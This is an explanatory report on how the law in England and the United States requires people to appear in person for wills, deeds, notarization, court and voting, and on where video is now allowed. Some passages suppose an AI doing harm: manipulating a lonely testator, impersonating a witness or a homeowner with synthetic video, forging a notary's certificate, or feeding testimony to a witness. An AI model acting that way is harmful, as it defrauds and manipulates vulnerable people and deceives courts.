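The Law Commission reports that fraud and forgery are not unusual in disputes over wills, and that the culprit is most often a relative, friend or carer. It also says that undue influence often happens in private. Witnesses can confirm that the testator signed, but they may know nothing about the months of pressure beforehand. An AI that can only communicate could not serve as a witness, but it could talk to a lonely person every evening about who deserved her money. If it persuaded her, she could sign a will that met every formal requirement.

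#### Video witnesses and electronic wills in England

During the pandemic, England allowed people to witness wills by video. *Public demand for digital Wills rises*, in the Solicitors Journal, explains that this permission has lapsed and that people who draft a will online must print it and sign it in ink.

A will witnessed by video can still be a paper will, since the testator can sign on paper while the witnesses watch on a screen. The National Law Review's *Electronic Wills Around the World* (2026) finds that jurisdictions often adopt either remote witnessing or electronic wills without the other. New South Wales and Queensland, for example, allow limited measures such as remote witnessing but do not fully recognize electronic wills.

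The Law Commission proposed both changes in May 2025. Its draft bill would let the witnesses to an electronic will, and anyone who signs on the testator's behalf, attend by video. An electronic will would also have to use a "reliable system" that links each signature to its signer at the time of signing, distinguishes the will from any copies, and protects it against changes or destruction that the testator has not authorised.

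Patterson (2026), in *Electronic Wills after Modernising Wills Law*, warns against reading the proposal as permission to sign a will on a screen. A typed name or a pasted image of a signature would not be enough, and the Commission doubted that even a qualified electronic signature, on its ordinary terms, would be. A file on a home computer or in a personal cloud account should not suffice to prove which version is the will. Patterson concludes that the Commission has specified a system that does not yet exist. People could eventually make wills electronically under these rules, but they would have more to prove than if they signed by hand.

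The bill has not reached Parliament. The government's initial reply, *Government response to the Law Commission report Making a Will* (2025), promised detailed consideration. The full response was due by 16 May 2026, but the National Law Review's *One Year and Counting* (2026) found none by late September. *The Justice And Home Affairs Committee Calls Out The Government Delays On Wills Law Reform* (2026), by the law firm Macfarlanes, reported in November that there was still none. By then the chair of a House of Lords committee had written to the minister to complain that people could use electronic documents to build up an estate but not to leave it to anybody.

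#### Electronic wills in the United States

More than a dozen American states now permit electronic wills in some form, according to the National Law Review. Some, including Utah and Colorado, have adopted the Uniform Electronic Wills Act, a 2019 model law. New York passed its own Electronic Wills Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in June 2027.

New York will require at least two witnesses in the testator's physical or "electronic presence", the latter meaning that they communicate in real time as if they were together. According to Mondaq's *New York Trusts And Estates Legislative Developments Of Which To Be Aware* (2026), the will must also be filed with the state court system, and anyone who signs for the testator must do so in the testator's physical presence. The English proposal would allow this substitute signer to attend by video.

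The witnesses in New York must be individuals domiciled in a state, so an AI cannot lawfully be one. It might try to impersonate a witness on a video call, using the kind of forged media that NIST warns about. If a court discovered that one of only two witnesses did not exist, the will would lack a required witness.

### The four questions applied

| | Ordinary contract | English deed signed by an individual | Will |
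|---|---|---|---|
| Whose body must be there? | Nobody's | The signer's and a witness's, together | In England, the testator's and at least two witnesses', together |
| Will video do? | Yes, but nobody has to watch | No | Not in England; for witnesses to electronic wills in New York from June 2027 |
| May another person stand in? | Yes, if authorised | Someone may sign at the signer's direction, in the signer's presence and before two witnesses | Someone may sign for the testator, with authority and in the testator's presence |
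| What follows if someone breaks the rule? | There is no presence rule to break; if the law requires signed writing, a court will usually not enforce the contract without it | The document is not a deed, though it may still count as a contract | In England the will is invalid, even if the testator's wishes are clear |

The Law Commission wants courts to be able to uphold a defective will when they are satisfied that it records the person's genuine and settled wishes. A missing witness would make a will harder to prove, but would no longer always make it invalid. Courts in Canada, Australia and New Zealand already have similar powers. Under the English proposal, the evidence could include electronic documents and video recordings, so judges would have to decide whether a recording was real.

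### Buying a house and making a will from a keyboard

Suppose Ben, who is in England, wants to buy Anna's house with a mortgage without leaving his desk. He can make his offer, hire a surveyor and apply for the loan online. The contract of sale must be in writing and signed by both parties, but the signatures can be electronic. An AI assistant could prepare all of these papers for him to approve.

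The mortgage is normally a deed, so Ben can sign it at his desk, but a witness must be physically present when he signs. Anna needs her own witness for the deed that transfers the house, which Ben may not have to sign. The Law Commission's 2019 report did not cover transfers and mortgages of registered land, so Ben's solicitor would also have to check the land registry's conditions for electronic documents.

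If Ben buys through a company with two directors, they can sign the company's mortgage deed in different places without a witness. Anna, who is selling as an individual, still needs a witness.

Ben now wants to leave his savings to his sister. He can write the will on his computer, but he has to print it and sign it in ink with two witnesses in the room. His sister should not be one of them if she is to receive the money. His company cannot make the will for him.

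If Ben were American, he could do more from his desk. E-SIGN covers the contract of sale and has special rules for an electronic promissory note secured on the house, but a county office usually won't record the deed unless it has been notarized. If he lived in New York, he could also make his will at his desk from June 2027, with two people watching on a screen.

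## Notarization in person and by video

If Anna's house were in the United States, she would normally need a notary to certify her deed. A notary is an officer the state commissions to check signers' identities. Until Virginia changed its law in 2011, American signers and notaries had to meet in person. Most states now let them meet by video.

### What a notary certifies

The National Association of Secretaries of State (NASS) represents the officials who oversee notaries in most states. According to NASS's *Remote Electronic Notarization*, a notary makes sure that a signature is authentic and that the signer knows what she is signing and is signing voluntarily. Every state requires the signer to appear before the notary, who must verify her identity. Besides deeds, people typically need a notary for powers of attorney, healthcare directives, affidavits and wills.

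What a notary certifies depends on the type of notarial act. The National Notary Association's *Mississippi*, a reference guide to that state's rules, sets out the main types.

For a deed, Anna would make an *acknowledgment*, a declaration to the notary that she signed the deed voluntarily and for the purpose stated in it. She need not sign in front of the notary, so she could have signed at home last week. The notary must either know her personally or see satisfactory evidence of her identity, and compares the signature on the deed with the one on her identification.

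In an *oath* or *affirmation*, Anna promises, on penalty of perjury, to tell the truth or carry out a duty. In a *verification*, she makes the same promise about a written statement. The notary certifies that she swore to the statement but does not certify that it is true. Similarly, an acknowledgment does not establish that Anna owns the house she is selling.

Notaries have less to rely on when they judge whether a signer understands a document. A new Alabama law lets them refuse to act if they suspect the signer is incapable, coerced or deceived, according to the National Notary Association's *AL Senate Bill 292*. A New York bill would go further and require a set conversation to establish that an owner understands what she is conveying. It was still in committee on 1 July, according to the Pennsylvania Association of Notaries' *Bill Tracking Report* (2026).

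The value of notarization depends on the notary. Mississippi requires no course, examination or background check, only a $5,000 bond and a few personal qualifications, including being at least 18 and a citizen or permanent resident, so an AI cannot become a notary there. California requires a course, an examination and fingerprints, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1977 (Irwin)* (2026).

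### Notaries who draft the deed

In civil-law countries such as Germany and France, where private law is set out in codes, a notary is a trained lawyer who drafts the deed, explains it to both parties and advises them on its consequences. An American notary, by contrast, can properly notarize Anna's deed without reading it, and one who is not a lawyer must not advise her on it.

In Fuller's terms, the American notary mainly supplies evidence, while the civil-law notary also supplies caution. Video affects these two jobs differently. A notary can explain a mortgage well over video but may find it harder to tell whether someone off camera is telling the signer to agree.

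Louisiana, which inherited much of its private law from France and Spain, permits online notarization of ordinary documents. Its online notarization law does not cover the *authentic act*, a more formal document that the parties sign before a notary and two witnesses. The Pennsylvania Association of Notaries reports that in spring 2026 both chambers of the legislature asked the Louisiana State Law Institute to study the question and draft a law that would allow authentic acts by video.

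The original version of a separate bill, the Louisiana Legislature's *SB 463* (2026), allowed a party to use a live video link to a notary and two witnesses to acknowledge a document that had already been signed. It excluded documents that the law requires to be authentic acts. In May the state Senate asked the same institute to study a video procedure of this kind. For now, Louisiana still requires physical presence for its most formal documents, but it is considering whether that is necessary.

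### Electronic does not mean remote

The Land Title Association of Mississippi's *NEW LAW* distinguishes four methods of notarization, which differ in where the signer is and what she signs. People often use "electronic notarization" for any method that involves a screen.

| Method | Where Anna is | What she signs |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | With the notary | Paper, in ink |
| In-person electronic | With the notary | An electronic document |
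| Remote ink-signed | Elsewhere, on live video | Paper, which she then sends to the notary |
| Remote online | Elsewhere, on live video | An electronic document |

Mississippi allows only the first two. Anna could sign her deed on a tablet there, but only in front of the notary.

Remote ink-signed notarization needs the least technology. Anna signs on camera and then mails the pages to the notary, as described in Stavvy's *Which States Allow Remote Online Notarization*. The notary has to be confident that the pages she mailed are the ones she signed on camera. A 2022 NASS slide presentation lists seven states that permanently adopted this method between 2019 and 2021, including Montana, Alabama and Illinois.

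### A notarization by video, step by step

The procedure varies by state, but many states have drawn on the NASS (2023) standards for electronic and remote notarization. Someone selling a house, for example, might use an online platform that connects her to a notary in Virginia.

The platform first checks Anna's identity. A notary who already knows her can rely on that, and some states accept a witness who vouches for her. Otherwise she has to pass more than one test. She typically shows her driving licence to the camera, and an outside service checks it against public or private data, a step called *credential analysis*. She may also have to answer questions drawn from records about her, such as which of four streets she once lived on. NIST does not accept such questions as verification.

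Anna and the notary then speak over live video. They must be able to see and hear each other at the same time, without a break. The notary looks at her face and the image of her licence, and checks that she is acting willingly. He can end the session if he is not satisfied.

Anna signs the deed electronically and acknowledges it. The notary adds a certificate, which must state that she appeared by video, and his electronic signature and seal. The seal carries his name, the state that appointed him, and the number and expiry date of his commission. He attaches all of this so that any later change to the deed will show. Nobody else may have access to his signature or seal, because anyone who did could notarize documents in his name.

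Finally, the notary records the act in an electronic journal and keeps the video. Utah approves only platforms that offer multi-factor authentication, tamper-evident recording and encrypted journals, according to the state's *Approved Remote Notary Vendors*.

Under the NASS standards, the notary must still be physically in the state that commissioned him, but Anna can be anywhere in the United States. She can also be abroad if the law of that country doesn't forbid it and the document has a sufficient connection with the United States, for example because it concerns a house there.

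If Anna later denies that she signed, a court can watch the recording. After a traditional notarization, the court may have only a stamp, a line in a journal and the notary's memory. California notaries must also take a thumbprint for certain documents, and a bill that Arizona's governor signed in April 2026 requires one in the journal too. The Arizona bill exempts remote notarizations whose recording meets set conditions, so it treats such a recording as a substitute for the thumbprint.

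### How many states allow it

Virginia's remote notarization law took effect in 2012. Montana followed in 2015, and Nevada and Texas in 2017. Because of the pandemic, other states then quickly allowed it too, some by temporary order. The Mississippi Secretary of State (2020) issued guidance under one such order in April 2020, although the state's permanent law still requires the signer to appear in person.

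Published counts of states that allow remote notarization range from 42 to 49, mainly because the sources count different things. The best count is 47 states and the District of Columbia, which is NASS's figure for places with a law that allows it. The National Notary Association's *CA Senate Bill 696* supports this figure, because California's enactment of a permanent law in 2023 left three states without one.

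ALTA, the American title insurance industry's trade association, counts 48 states because it includes those that only issued an executive order. The figure of 49 comes from *Is Remote Online Notarization Legal and Available in All States?* (Motto, 2026), a page published by the notarization platform Proof. The same page later lists 42 states with a law in force, three whose laws have not taken effect and five with no law, which adds up to 45 states with a law rather than 49.

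The five states Motto lists are Alabama, Connecticut, Georgia, Mississippi and South Carolina. The official count allows only three, most likely Georgia, Mississippi and South Carolina. Alabama has had a law on remote ink-signed notarization since 2021. Georgia nearly joined the majority, but its bill failed again this year, according to the Metro Atlanta Chamber's *2026 Sine Die Report* (2026).

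Notaries can't always start working online as soon as a law allows it. California's notaries must wait until the Secretary of State has finished a technology project to support secure sessions and preserve the records. The project's deadline is 1 January 2030, but she can ask for more time if she notifies the legislature and the governor a year earlier. The California Secretary of State's *Notary Handbook 2025* (2025) says online notarization will begin by that date or when the project is complete, whichever is earlier. Another law to prepare for it, AB 1977, adds a written examination for notaries who want to renew their commissions, and was chaptered on 18 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1977* (2026).

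Californians can already have documents notarized by video, because their state recognizes the acts of notaries elsewhere. The California Senate Judiciary Committee says legislators passed the 2023 law partly for this reason. They worried that residents would increasingly turn to notaries in states with weaker data protection.

In most of the country, states that forbid their own notaries to work by video still tend to accept a document that a Virginia notary certified by video. To keep a presence requirement, a state must also refuse such documents. According to Motto, Connecticut does this for sales of local real estate by applying its ban to notaries from other states. A lender or other recipient may also have its own policy against video notarization.

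Congress has considered making recognition mandatory. The SECURE Notarization Act would let notaries in every state remotely notarize documents that affect interstate commerce, set minimum standards, and require federal courts and other states to accept those notarizations. The House of Representatives passed an earlier version by voice vote in February 2023, but it did not become law. House members introduced a new version, the U.S. Congress' *Securing and Enabling Commerce Using Remote and Electronic Notarization Act of 2025* (2025), in March 2025, and a Senate version followed in May. Neither had left committee by 1 July 2026, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 1777 (119th) Congressional Activities* still lists the House bill as in committee.

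Some states are dropping the notary requirement for certain documents. Since May 2026, Utah has authorised counties to accept digitally authenticated records instead of notarized ones. Hawaii will let insurers take over the title to a wrecked car using documents signed electronically without a notary. In place of notarization, the insurer must compensate the state official responsible if this leads to a claim.

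### Does appearing in person prevent fraud?

*Seller impersonation* has done more than any other kind of fraud to revive interest in physical presence. Someone pretends to be Anna, finds a buyer for her house and signs the deed in her name. A forged deed generally does not transfer ownership, so Anna should keep the house. But she may have to go to court to correct the property record, and the buyer may never recover the money.

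The Alabama Legislature's *Alabama Property Protection Act of 2026* (2026), which took effect on 1 October 2026, lists this fraud among its targets. It makes the fraudulent sale of a home a felony, provides a way to remove false deeds from the record, and prohibits remote notarization of deeds for certain transactions. Where a notary may still act remotely, he must refuse if the signer's image appears to be artificially generated, but this helps only if he notices.

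The California Senate Judiciary Committee raised a more general doubt in a footnote, calling it "unclear for how long" a video session could count as equivalent to appearing in person, given the state of deepfake technology. The committee cited a news report about software that scammers use to put another person's face on their own during Zoom or Teams calls, rather than a case in which a notary had been deceived.

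That software doesn't work when the signer has to meet the notary in person. A human being has to pose as Anna, look enough like the photograph on a licence, and be willing to be seen and perhaps leave a thumbprint. This is a real obstacle for an AI that can only communicate, and the human accomplice would take a serious risk.

An in-person notary may be worse at checking the licence, however, because he may have only his own eyes to rely on, while an online platform checks it against outside data. A stranger with an excellent forgery might therefore be more likely to fool a notary across a desk in Mississippi than one on video. The video notary might be easier to fool for someone with a synthetic face and Anna's real licence details.

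It is also possible to commit this fraud without meeting a notary in any form. A forger can copy a genuine notary's seal onto a deed and send it to the county office. Several bills in the Pennsylvania Association of Notaries' list address this problem:

- Missouri legislators proposed to make it a serious felony for someone who is not a notary to obtain a notary's stamp from a manufacturer.
- A Hawaii bill would void a recorded document once the notary named on it attests that the notarization was fraudulent.
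- An Arizona bill, as introduced, would have made county recorders check a notary's status before recording a quitclaim deed, which transfers whatever interest the signer has without promising that there is any.

A rule that Anna must appear before the notary won't stop a forged certificate unless somebody contacts the notary or checks the journal. The county office is better placed to catch the forgery. Since July 2026, Virginia has required court clerks with electronic land records to run a system that alerts owners to filings against their property, so the real Anna can learn of a sale she didn't make.

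Georgia, Mississippi and South Carolina are apparently the only states without a remote notarization law, and all three considered bills against deed or title fraud in 2026. This is weak evidence about whether in-person notarization prevents fraud, since an impostor in those states could use an online notary from another state. But it suggests that a state cannot solve the problem by barring its own notaries from working by video.

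A comparison of fraud rates in person and by video would settle the matter, but none appears to exist. The available figures show how often people use the technology. NotaryCam, one platform, reported more than 154,000 online notarizations in 2024, according to ALTA. In an ALTA survey, wholly or partly digital closings made up 10% of property transactions in 2022, up from 7% the year before. To compare the risks, researchers would also need the number of fraudulent notarizations of each kind, including those nobody has discovered. Recordings could distort even a careful count, because they make fraud by video easier to prove.

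Maryland has set up a task force on deed fraud that may produce better figures. Until better figures exist, a legislature that bans remotely notarized deeds is relying on a plausible account of how the fraud works. That account is strongest for synthetic faces and weakest for forged seals, because someone who forges a notary's seal doesn't appear before a notary at all.

### What a notarized deed still demands

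An American deed requires two people, Anna and the notary. In Mississippi they must be in the same place, but in states that allow online notarization they can meet by video from hundreds of miles apart, as long as the notary stays in his own state. Whether video is acceptable therefore depends on where the notary is and, for real estate, often on where the property is.

Anna can use a power of attorney to let another person sign for her. Under Mississippi's rules, this legal agent appears before the notary, proves his own identity and declares that he had authority to sign. He cannot send someone else to make that declaration. Anna would usually have appeared before a notary herself earlier, to have the power of attorney notarized. The rule for oaths is stricter, because the person who swears the oath must be the one who appears.

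If Anna skips the notary, her deed may still bind her and Ben, but he will have trouble recording it. Mississippi records real estate documents only if someone has acknowledged or proved them. If the deed isn't recorded, Ben could lose out to a later buyer or lender who didn't know about his purchase. This is milder than the English rule on wills, which makes the document void, but it still gives Ben a strong reason to insist on a notary.

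If an AI assistant handled the paperwork, Anna would only have to appear on screen for a few minutes. An AI trying to sell the house without her knowledge would have to impersonate her on video, find a human to impersonate her in person, or forge the notary's certificate.

The recording would deter the human impostor more than the AI, because he would leave the police a picture of his own face. If the AI used a synthetic video of Anna, the police would have only her face and would have to trace the culprit through the payment details, the platform's login records and the account that received Ben's money.

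## Appearing in court

In legal usage, a person can "appear" in a court case by filing papers, sending a lawyer, testifying, or being physically present as the defendant in a criminal trial. Courts have moved some of these online much more than others.

Suppose Ben, who lives in Ohio, sues Anna in federal court because she hid serious water damage when she sold him a house in Mississippi. Anna's lawyer appears for her by filing a reply, and nobody has to go to court. If the case reaches trial, she will probably have to testify. If a prosecutor also charges her with fraud over the sale, she will have to attend that trial herself.

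| | US federal courts | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Filing papers | Online for lawyers; by post, or online where the court allows it, for people without one | Online for many civil claims |
| Sending a lawyer | Usual in civil cases; the judge decides whether a hearing is by video | Usual in civil cases; the judge decides whether a hearing is by video |
| Testifying at trial | By video only in unusual circumstances, especially in criminal cases | By video with the court's permission |
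| Attending as a criminal defendant | Some early hearings and minor cases by video, with the defendant's consent; felony pleas, trials and sentencings in person | By video if the court finds it in the interests of justice |

### Filing papers and sending a lawyer

Federal courts require lawyers to file electronically, but a person without a lawyer generally needs a court order or a local rule that allows it. The Advisory Committee on Civil Rules (2026) has proposed a change to federal civil procedure that would give these litigants more electronic access, and the proposal is open for public comment until 15 February 2027. They can already file by mail without traveling to the courthouse, so the change would save them postage and time.

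Someone must also sign each court paper. If Anna has a lawyer, the lawyer signs, and the court can punish a lawyer who makes claims without a reasonable inquiry into the facts. An AI can draft the whole document, but a human is responsible for it.

Federal law lets individuals conduct their own cases, but companies must hire a lawyer, however well their directors know the dispute. Rinehart's description of human attorneys as "the legally recognized interfaces between humans and the state" is therefore accurate for companies but too strong for individuals.

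*Rowland v. California Men's Colony*, a 1993 US Supreme Court decision, is the usual authority for the rule that a corporation can appear in federal court only through a licensed lawyer. An association of prisoners wanted to sue without paying court fees, under a statute that helps any "person" too poor to pay them. The Court held, by five votes to four, that only human beings qualify. It relied partly on the long-established rule about lawyers, which it treated as settled.

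A company can't speak for itself, so whoever speaks for it in court is representing someone else, which is practising law. Requiring a licence also means the judge deals with someone who is trained and subject to professional discipline. English courts are more flexible and let an employee represent a company at a civil trial if the company authorises it and the judge gives permission.

Neither system requires the owner to meet the company's lawyer. The owner, or an AI assistant acting for the owner, could hire the lawyer by email, although the lawyer would normally have to check who the client was.

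### Testifying in a civil trial

Rule 43(a) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires witnesses to testify in open court. A judge may allow live video only "for good cause in compelling circumstances and with appropriate safeguards". An official note from 1996 gives the example of a witness who unexpectedly falls ill or has an accident, and judges still follow it closely. Anna would therefore struggle to get permission if her only reason were that she lives far from the courthouse.

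The Advisory Committee on Civil Rules is considering whether to remove the words "compelling circumstances". Its working draft would still require good cause for each remote witness, and inconvenience alone would not be enough. The committee argues that when a witness can't attend, the alternative to video is usually a deposition, which is testimony taken before the trial. That testimony may be out of date by the trial, and jurors find it hard to concentrate while someone reads out a transcript. The committee also gives the example of a witness who crosses the country to spend 15 minutes confirming that an exhibit is genuine.

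Opponents of easing the limits on remote testimony expect many more requests for it. Bloomberg Government's *Judicial Proposal to Ease Remote Testimony Limits Draws Concerns* (2026) reports that one chief judge feared being "besieged". Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Rules Suggestion in Support of the “Compelling Circumstances” Requirement* argues that the change would make trials less solemn and that depositions already solve the problem.

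It is hard to tell how often the present wording keeps out a witness whom the judge would like to hear. A lawyer on the rules committee's staff found no decision in which a judge said this had happened, but the committee points out that few judges would bother to write an opinion saying they would have preferred a different rule.

The amendment is still at an early stage. U.S. Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026), published in August, does not list Rule 43 as open for comment, so the 1996 test still applies.

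A related amendment is closer to adoption and would make it easier to compel people to testify by video. Federal courts generally cannot order a witness to travel more than 100 miles. In 2023 a federal appeals court held in *In re Kirkland* that this limit also prevents courts from compelling a distant witness to testify by video, even from a room near home. The amendment would measure the distance to the place where the witness testifies. The committee unanimously recommended it in April 2026, and it would take effect on 1 December 2027 under the timetable in ArentFox Schiff's *No Courthouse, No Problem*.

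A judge in an English civil court may allow evidence by video even without compelling circumstances, although official guidance says this is not as good as having the witness in the room.

An AI could not testify by video in its own name in either country, because a witness has to be a person who swears or affirms that the evidence is true. But a human witness testifying by video could read out answers that an AI displays on a second screen. The lawyers and the judge would have to deal with this when they agree on safeguards.

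### Defendants in criminal cases

Criminal courts are stricter about the defendant's presence. The main federal rule, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure Rule 43*, requires the defendant to be present at the first appearance, the arraignment (when the court reads the charges), the plea, every stage of the trial, and sentencing. This rule is separate from the civil rule on testimony, which has the same number.

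Other rules allow video for the first appearance and the arraignment if the defendant consents. If the maximum sentence for the offence is a year or less, the court may also let a defendant who consents in writing plead, stand trial and be sentenced by video or in their absence. An organisation only has to send its lawyer. If prosecutors charged Anna's company with a felony but did not charge Anna, she would not have to attend.

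A human defendant can lose the right to attend by disrupting the trial or by leaving after it begins. But the Supreme Court held in *Crosby v. United States* (1993) that the federal rules of criminal procedure do not allow a court to try someone who disappeared before the trial started. English courts can try such a defendant, though judges must take great care in deciding whether to do so.

During the pandemic, Congress let federal courts hold many criminal hearings by video or telephone with the defendant's consent. These could include felony pleas and sentencings if a judge found that delay would seriously harm the interests of justice, but not trials. The authority expired in May 2023, 30 days after the national emergency ended. A permanent rule, in effect since December 2023, allows felony pleas and sentencings by video in a future emergency, but only after the federal judiciary's governing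 body declares one.

England and Wales kept much more of what they had adopted. Under a 2022 act, a criminal court may let a defendant, witness or lawyer take part by live link if this is in the interests of justice. Even a jury can attend by video if all the jurors sit together.

### Confronting witnesses

In the United States, the defendant's presence also serves the Sixth Amendment right "to be confronted with the witnesses against him". The Supreme Court has twice ruled on whether this means meeting them face to face.

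In *Coy v. Iowa* (1988), two 13-year-old girls testified that a man had sexually assaulted them. The trial court had put a screen between them and the defendant, so that he could see them dimly but they couldn't see him. The Supreme Court held that this violated his right to meet his accusers face to face, because it is harder to lie about a person in his presence. A state law that presumed all such children would suffer trauma could not justify the screen without a finding that these two girls needed protection.

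*Maryland v. Craig* (1990) allowed an exception to face-to-face testimony, by five votes to four. A child testified about abuse and was cross-examined in a separate room with the prosecutor and the defence lawyer, while the defendant, judge and jury watched on one-way television. The Court held that a state may do this when it is necessary to further an important public policy and the testimony is otherwise reliable. The judge must find that the particular child would suffer serious distress from testifying in front of the defendant.

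Saving a witness a long flight would not normally meet that test. Most federal appeals courts that have considered the question also apply the test to two-way video, although the one that covers New York has been more permissive. In 2002 the Supreme Court declined to adopt a proposed rule that would have let absent witnesses testify by two-way video in exceptional circumstances. Courts are therefore unlikely to move criminal testimony online just because video technology improves.

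### An AI-generated speaker in New York

In March 2025, Jerome Dewald, who was representing himself in an employment dispute, used an AI-generated avatar to present his argument to a New York appeals court. The court had granted his request to argue by video, but *US man uses AI-avatar to plead case in court* (Robbie, 2025) reports that he had not disclosed that the video would show an avatar.

The judges noticed within seconds, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune (2025). Justice Sallie Manzanet-Daniels asked whether the man on the screen was a lawyer in the case. Dewald, who was in the courtroom, explained that he had generated the man. She had the video switched off and told Dewald that she did not appreciate being misled.

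According to JD Supra's *AI Update*, Dewald later apologised, and his case was still pending that April. *AI Update* also reports that Arizona's Supreme Court had begun using two avatars to summarise rulings for the public. A court may therefore accept a synthetic speaker when everyone knows what it is and nobody's rights depend on who is speaking.

Dewald was a real litigant who was entitled to argue his case and had come in person, so the episode was not an AI's failed attempt to appear in court, as it is sometimes described. It is also weak evidence that judges can detect a fake, because the avatar looked nothing like Dewald and he did not try to keep up the pretence when the judge questioned him. A live imitation of a real lawyer at a video hearing would be a harder test.

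### What changes when people appear by video

Two large American studies compared in-person and video hearings. Both concern people in custody, who have little choice about how they appear.

#### Bail hearings in Cook County

On 1 June 1999, Cook County, Illinois, began holding most of Chicago's felony bail hearings by closed-circuit television. Defendants stayed in a basement room while the judge and lawyers sat in the courtroom. *Efficiency and Cost* (Diamond, Bowman and colleagues, 2010) analysed 645,117 bail decisions from 1991 to 2007 to test whether the average monthly bail, adjusted for inflation, jumped when the video system began.

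Average bail rose by 51%, or about $21,000, in cases that no longer had live hearings. The increase was between 54% and 90% for each of the six offences examined separately, including burglary and armed robbery. Homicide and serious sexual assault cases, which still had live hearings, served as a comparison group. Average bail in those cases rose by 13%, which was not statistically significant. They made up less than 3% of all cases, so that estimate is imprecise, and a rise of 30% would also be consistent with the data.

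The sudden jump is good evidence that the new system raised bail, but Diamond and colleagues say that they cannot tell which features caused the increase. Defendants appeared on a screen, in a black-and-white picture that sometimes flickered, and poor contrast made dark-skinned defendants especially hard to see. Hearings lasted about 30 seconds. Defence lawyers sat in the courtroom and usually had not met their clients. The county had also moved all the hearings to one building a few months earlier.

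One of the researchers, Locke Bowman, had brought a lawsuit against the system, and the county returned to live hearings in December 2008 after seeing the preliminary results. His involvement is a reason to look closely at the method, though the size and timing of the jump do not depend on a subtle statistical choice. The UNC School of Government notes that the study covers only felonies and bail amounts. The school found no research on how video affects misdemeanour cases or other conditions of release.

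#### Immigration hearings

*Remote Adjudication in Immigration* (Eagly, 2015) examined 153,835 cases of adults detained throughout their US immigration proceedings. Judges decided the cases in 2011 and 2012, about a quarter of them by video. They ordered removal for 83% of people who appeared by video and 80% of those who appeared in person.

Judges did not seem to be harsher on people who appeared by video. They granted permission to stay, such as asylum, to 40% of applicants in both the video and in-person groups. But 7% of the video group applied, compared with 10% of the in-person group. People who appeared by video were also 15% to 18% less likely to have a lawyer.

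In the eight court areas that heavily used both methods, the gap in removals was wider, at 88% by video and 83% in person. Judges there also granted fewer applications by video, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after Eagly accounted for the judge, the charge, the person's nationality and whether they had a lawyer. With similar adjustments, people who appeared in person were 90% more likely to apply to stay and 35% more likely to have a lawyer.

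Eagly also visited courts and interviewed people who worked in them. She suggests that detainees took part less because they saw video hearings as unfair or not quite real, had technical problems, and found it harder to deal with the lawyers and the judge. One immigration judge worried that he looked to them like "a big, disembodied head on the television".

These cases were not randomly assigned to video. Whether a hearing used video usually depended on where the detention centre was and whether the courtroom had the equipment, so judges weren't sending weak cases to video. But detention centres may differ in other ways, including how easily a detainee can find a lawyer nearby. The study also excludes anyone the government released before their case ended.

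Remote hearings appear to have gone better since then. *Use of Remote Technology in Immigration Hearings*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that agency officials and selected court users generally viewed remote hearings favourably. It also found that courts held more hearings in person relative to remote ones between the 2022 and 2025 fiscal years. Favourable opinions don't establish that outcomes are now equal, since the detainees in Eagly's study fared worse mainly because of applications they never made.

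Both studies suggest that appearing in person can benefit someone who has a lot to lose and little legal help. Neither tested whether it helps a court catch impostors, and a company with an experienced lawyer has much less reason to fear appearing by video.

### Who can stay away

Who must physically attend court depends on the proceeding. Nobody has to attend to file documents, and at most civil hearings it is enough for a lawyer to attend. A witness cannot send a substitute to testify, nor can a human defendant send one to stand trial. In England, whether someone can appear by video is mainly up to the judge, but in American criminal cases the rules and the Constitution leave judges much less choice.

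The consequences of staying away also differ. A judge may refuse to hear a witness who appears by video without permission. If a court wrongly tries a defendant in her absence, she can ask an appeals court to overturn the conviction. A party who ignores a civil claim can lose by default, without a trial. The court clerk must record the default once the other side proves it. The Advisory Committee on Civil Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) proposes replacing the word "must", and the proposal is open for comment.

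Suppose Ben bought the house through a company and lets an AI assistant manage the company's claim against Anna. The assistant can choose a lawyer, send instructions and review every document. The company has to pay the lawyer, but Ben may not have to attend anything in person for months. Most civil cases end without a trial, often in a settlement, which the assistant could also negotiate.

Anna can make this harder by having her lawyer demand a deposition from the company, which must name a person to testify on its behalf about the information it has. If the assistant made all the decisions, Ben or an employee would have to learn what it did and answer questions under oath. The deposition can take place by video if both sides agree or the judge orders it, but a witness who lies can still be prosecuted. A company with something to hide might prefer to drop the claim to avoid testifying.

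It could also put an arbitration clause in its contracts, so that a private arbitrator would decide disputes instead of a court. Remote testimony is already common in arbitration, according to a lawyer on the Advisory Committee on Civil Rules.

The company has less freedom if Anna sues it. It still needs a lawyer, and if it does not respond, she can obtain a judgment and ask the court to take money from its bank account, even if nobody from the company is in the courtroom.

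## Voting in elections, legislatures and companies

Anna can send a lawyer to speak for her in a civil court, but not to vote for her in a general election. If she owns shares in a company, almost anyone can vote them for her. If she sits on the company's board, she has to vote herself, although she may be able to do so by email.

### Why voters cannot hand over their votes

Voters generally can't delegate their vote in a public election. A homeowner can sign a power of attorney that lets someone else sell her house, but no American state lets that person use it to vote in her place. If people could sign away their votes, an employer or a husband could demand them, and a rich candidate could buy them in bulk. The secret ballot also helps prevent this, since few people will pay for a vote they can't see.

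US federal law lets voters who are blind, disabled or unable to read choose a helper, as long as it isn't their employer or union representative. The helper marks the ballot as the voter directs.

Britain makes a limited exception to the general rule. Voters in England who will be abroad on polling day can appoint a proxy to vote for them at their polling station. The proxy must be entitled to vote, which excludes an AI, and must show photo identification in a parliamentary election. A proxy may act for at most four people, no more than two of whom may be ordinary voters living in the UK, so one person can't collect votes on a large scale. Voters have to trust their proxy, because the ballot is secret and they can't check how the proxy voted.

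### Registering and voting

A voter may have to appear in person when she registers, when she votes, both times or not at all. In Ohio, a voter can register online with her state driving licence number and vote by post without meeting an election official, although she must have visited a licensing office at some point to get the licence.

If Maria had gone to a polling station, an official would have seen her but might not have confirmed who she was. About three dozen states ask for identification at the polls, according to KIOS's *A Republican plan to overhaul voting is back* (2026). Some require a photograph, while others accept a bank statement, which shows only that the person holding it has Maria's post. But an impostor still has to appear in person for each vote, and a poll worker may remember his face.

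Postal voting removes that visit. The election office sends a ballot to Maria's registered address, and she marks it, seals it and signs the envelope. Staff check the signature or an identity number against their records, then separate the ballot from the envelope so that nobody can match it to her. Americans cast at least 33.9 million postal ballots in the November 2026 midterm elections, according to a University of Florida count reported in States Newsroom's *Democratic state officials, USPS battle over Trump mail ballot rule*.

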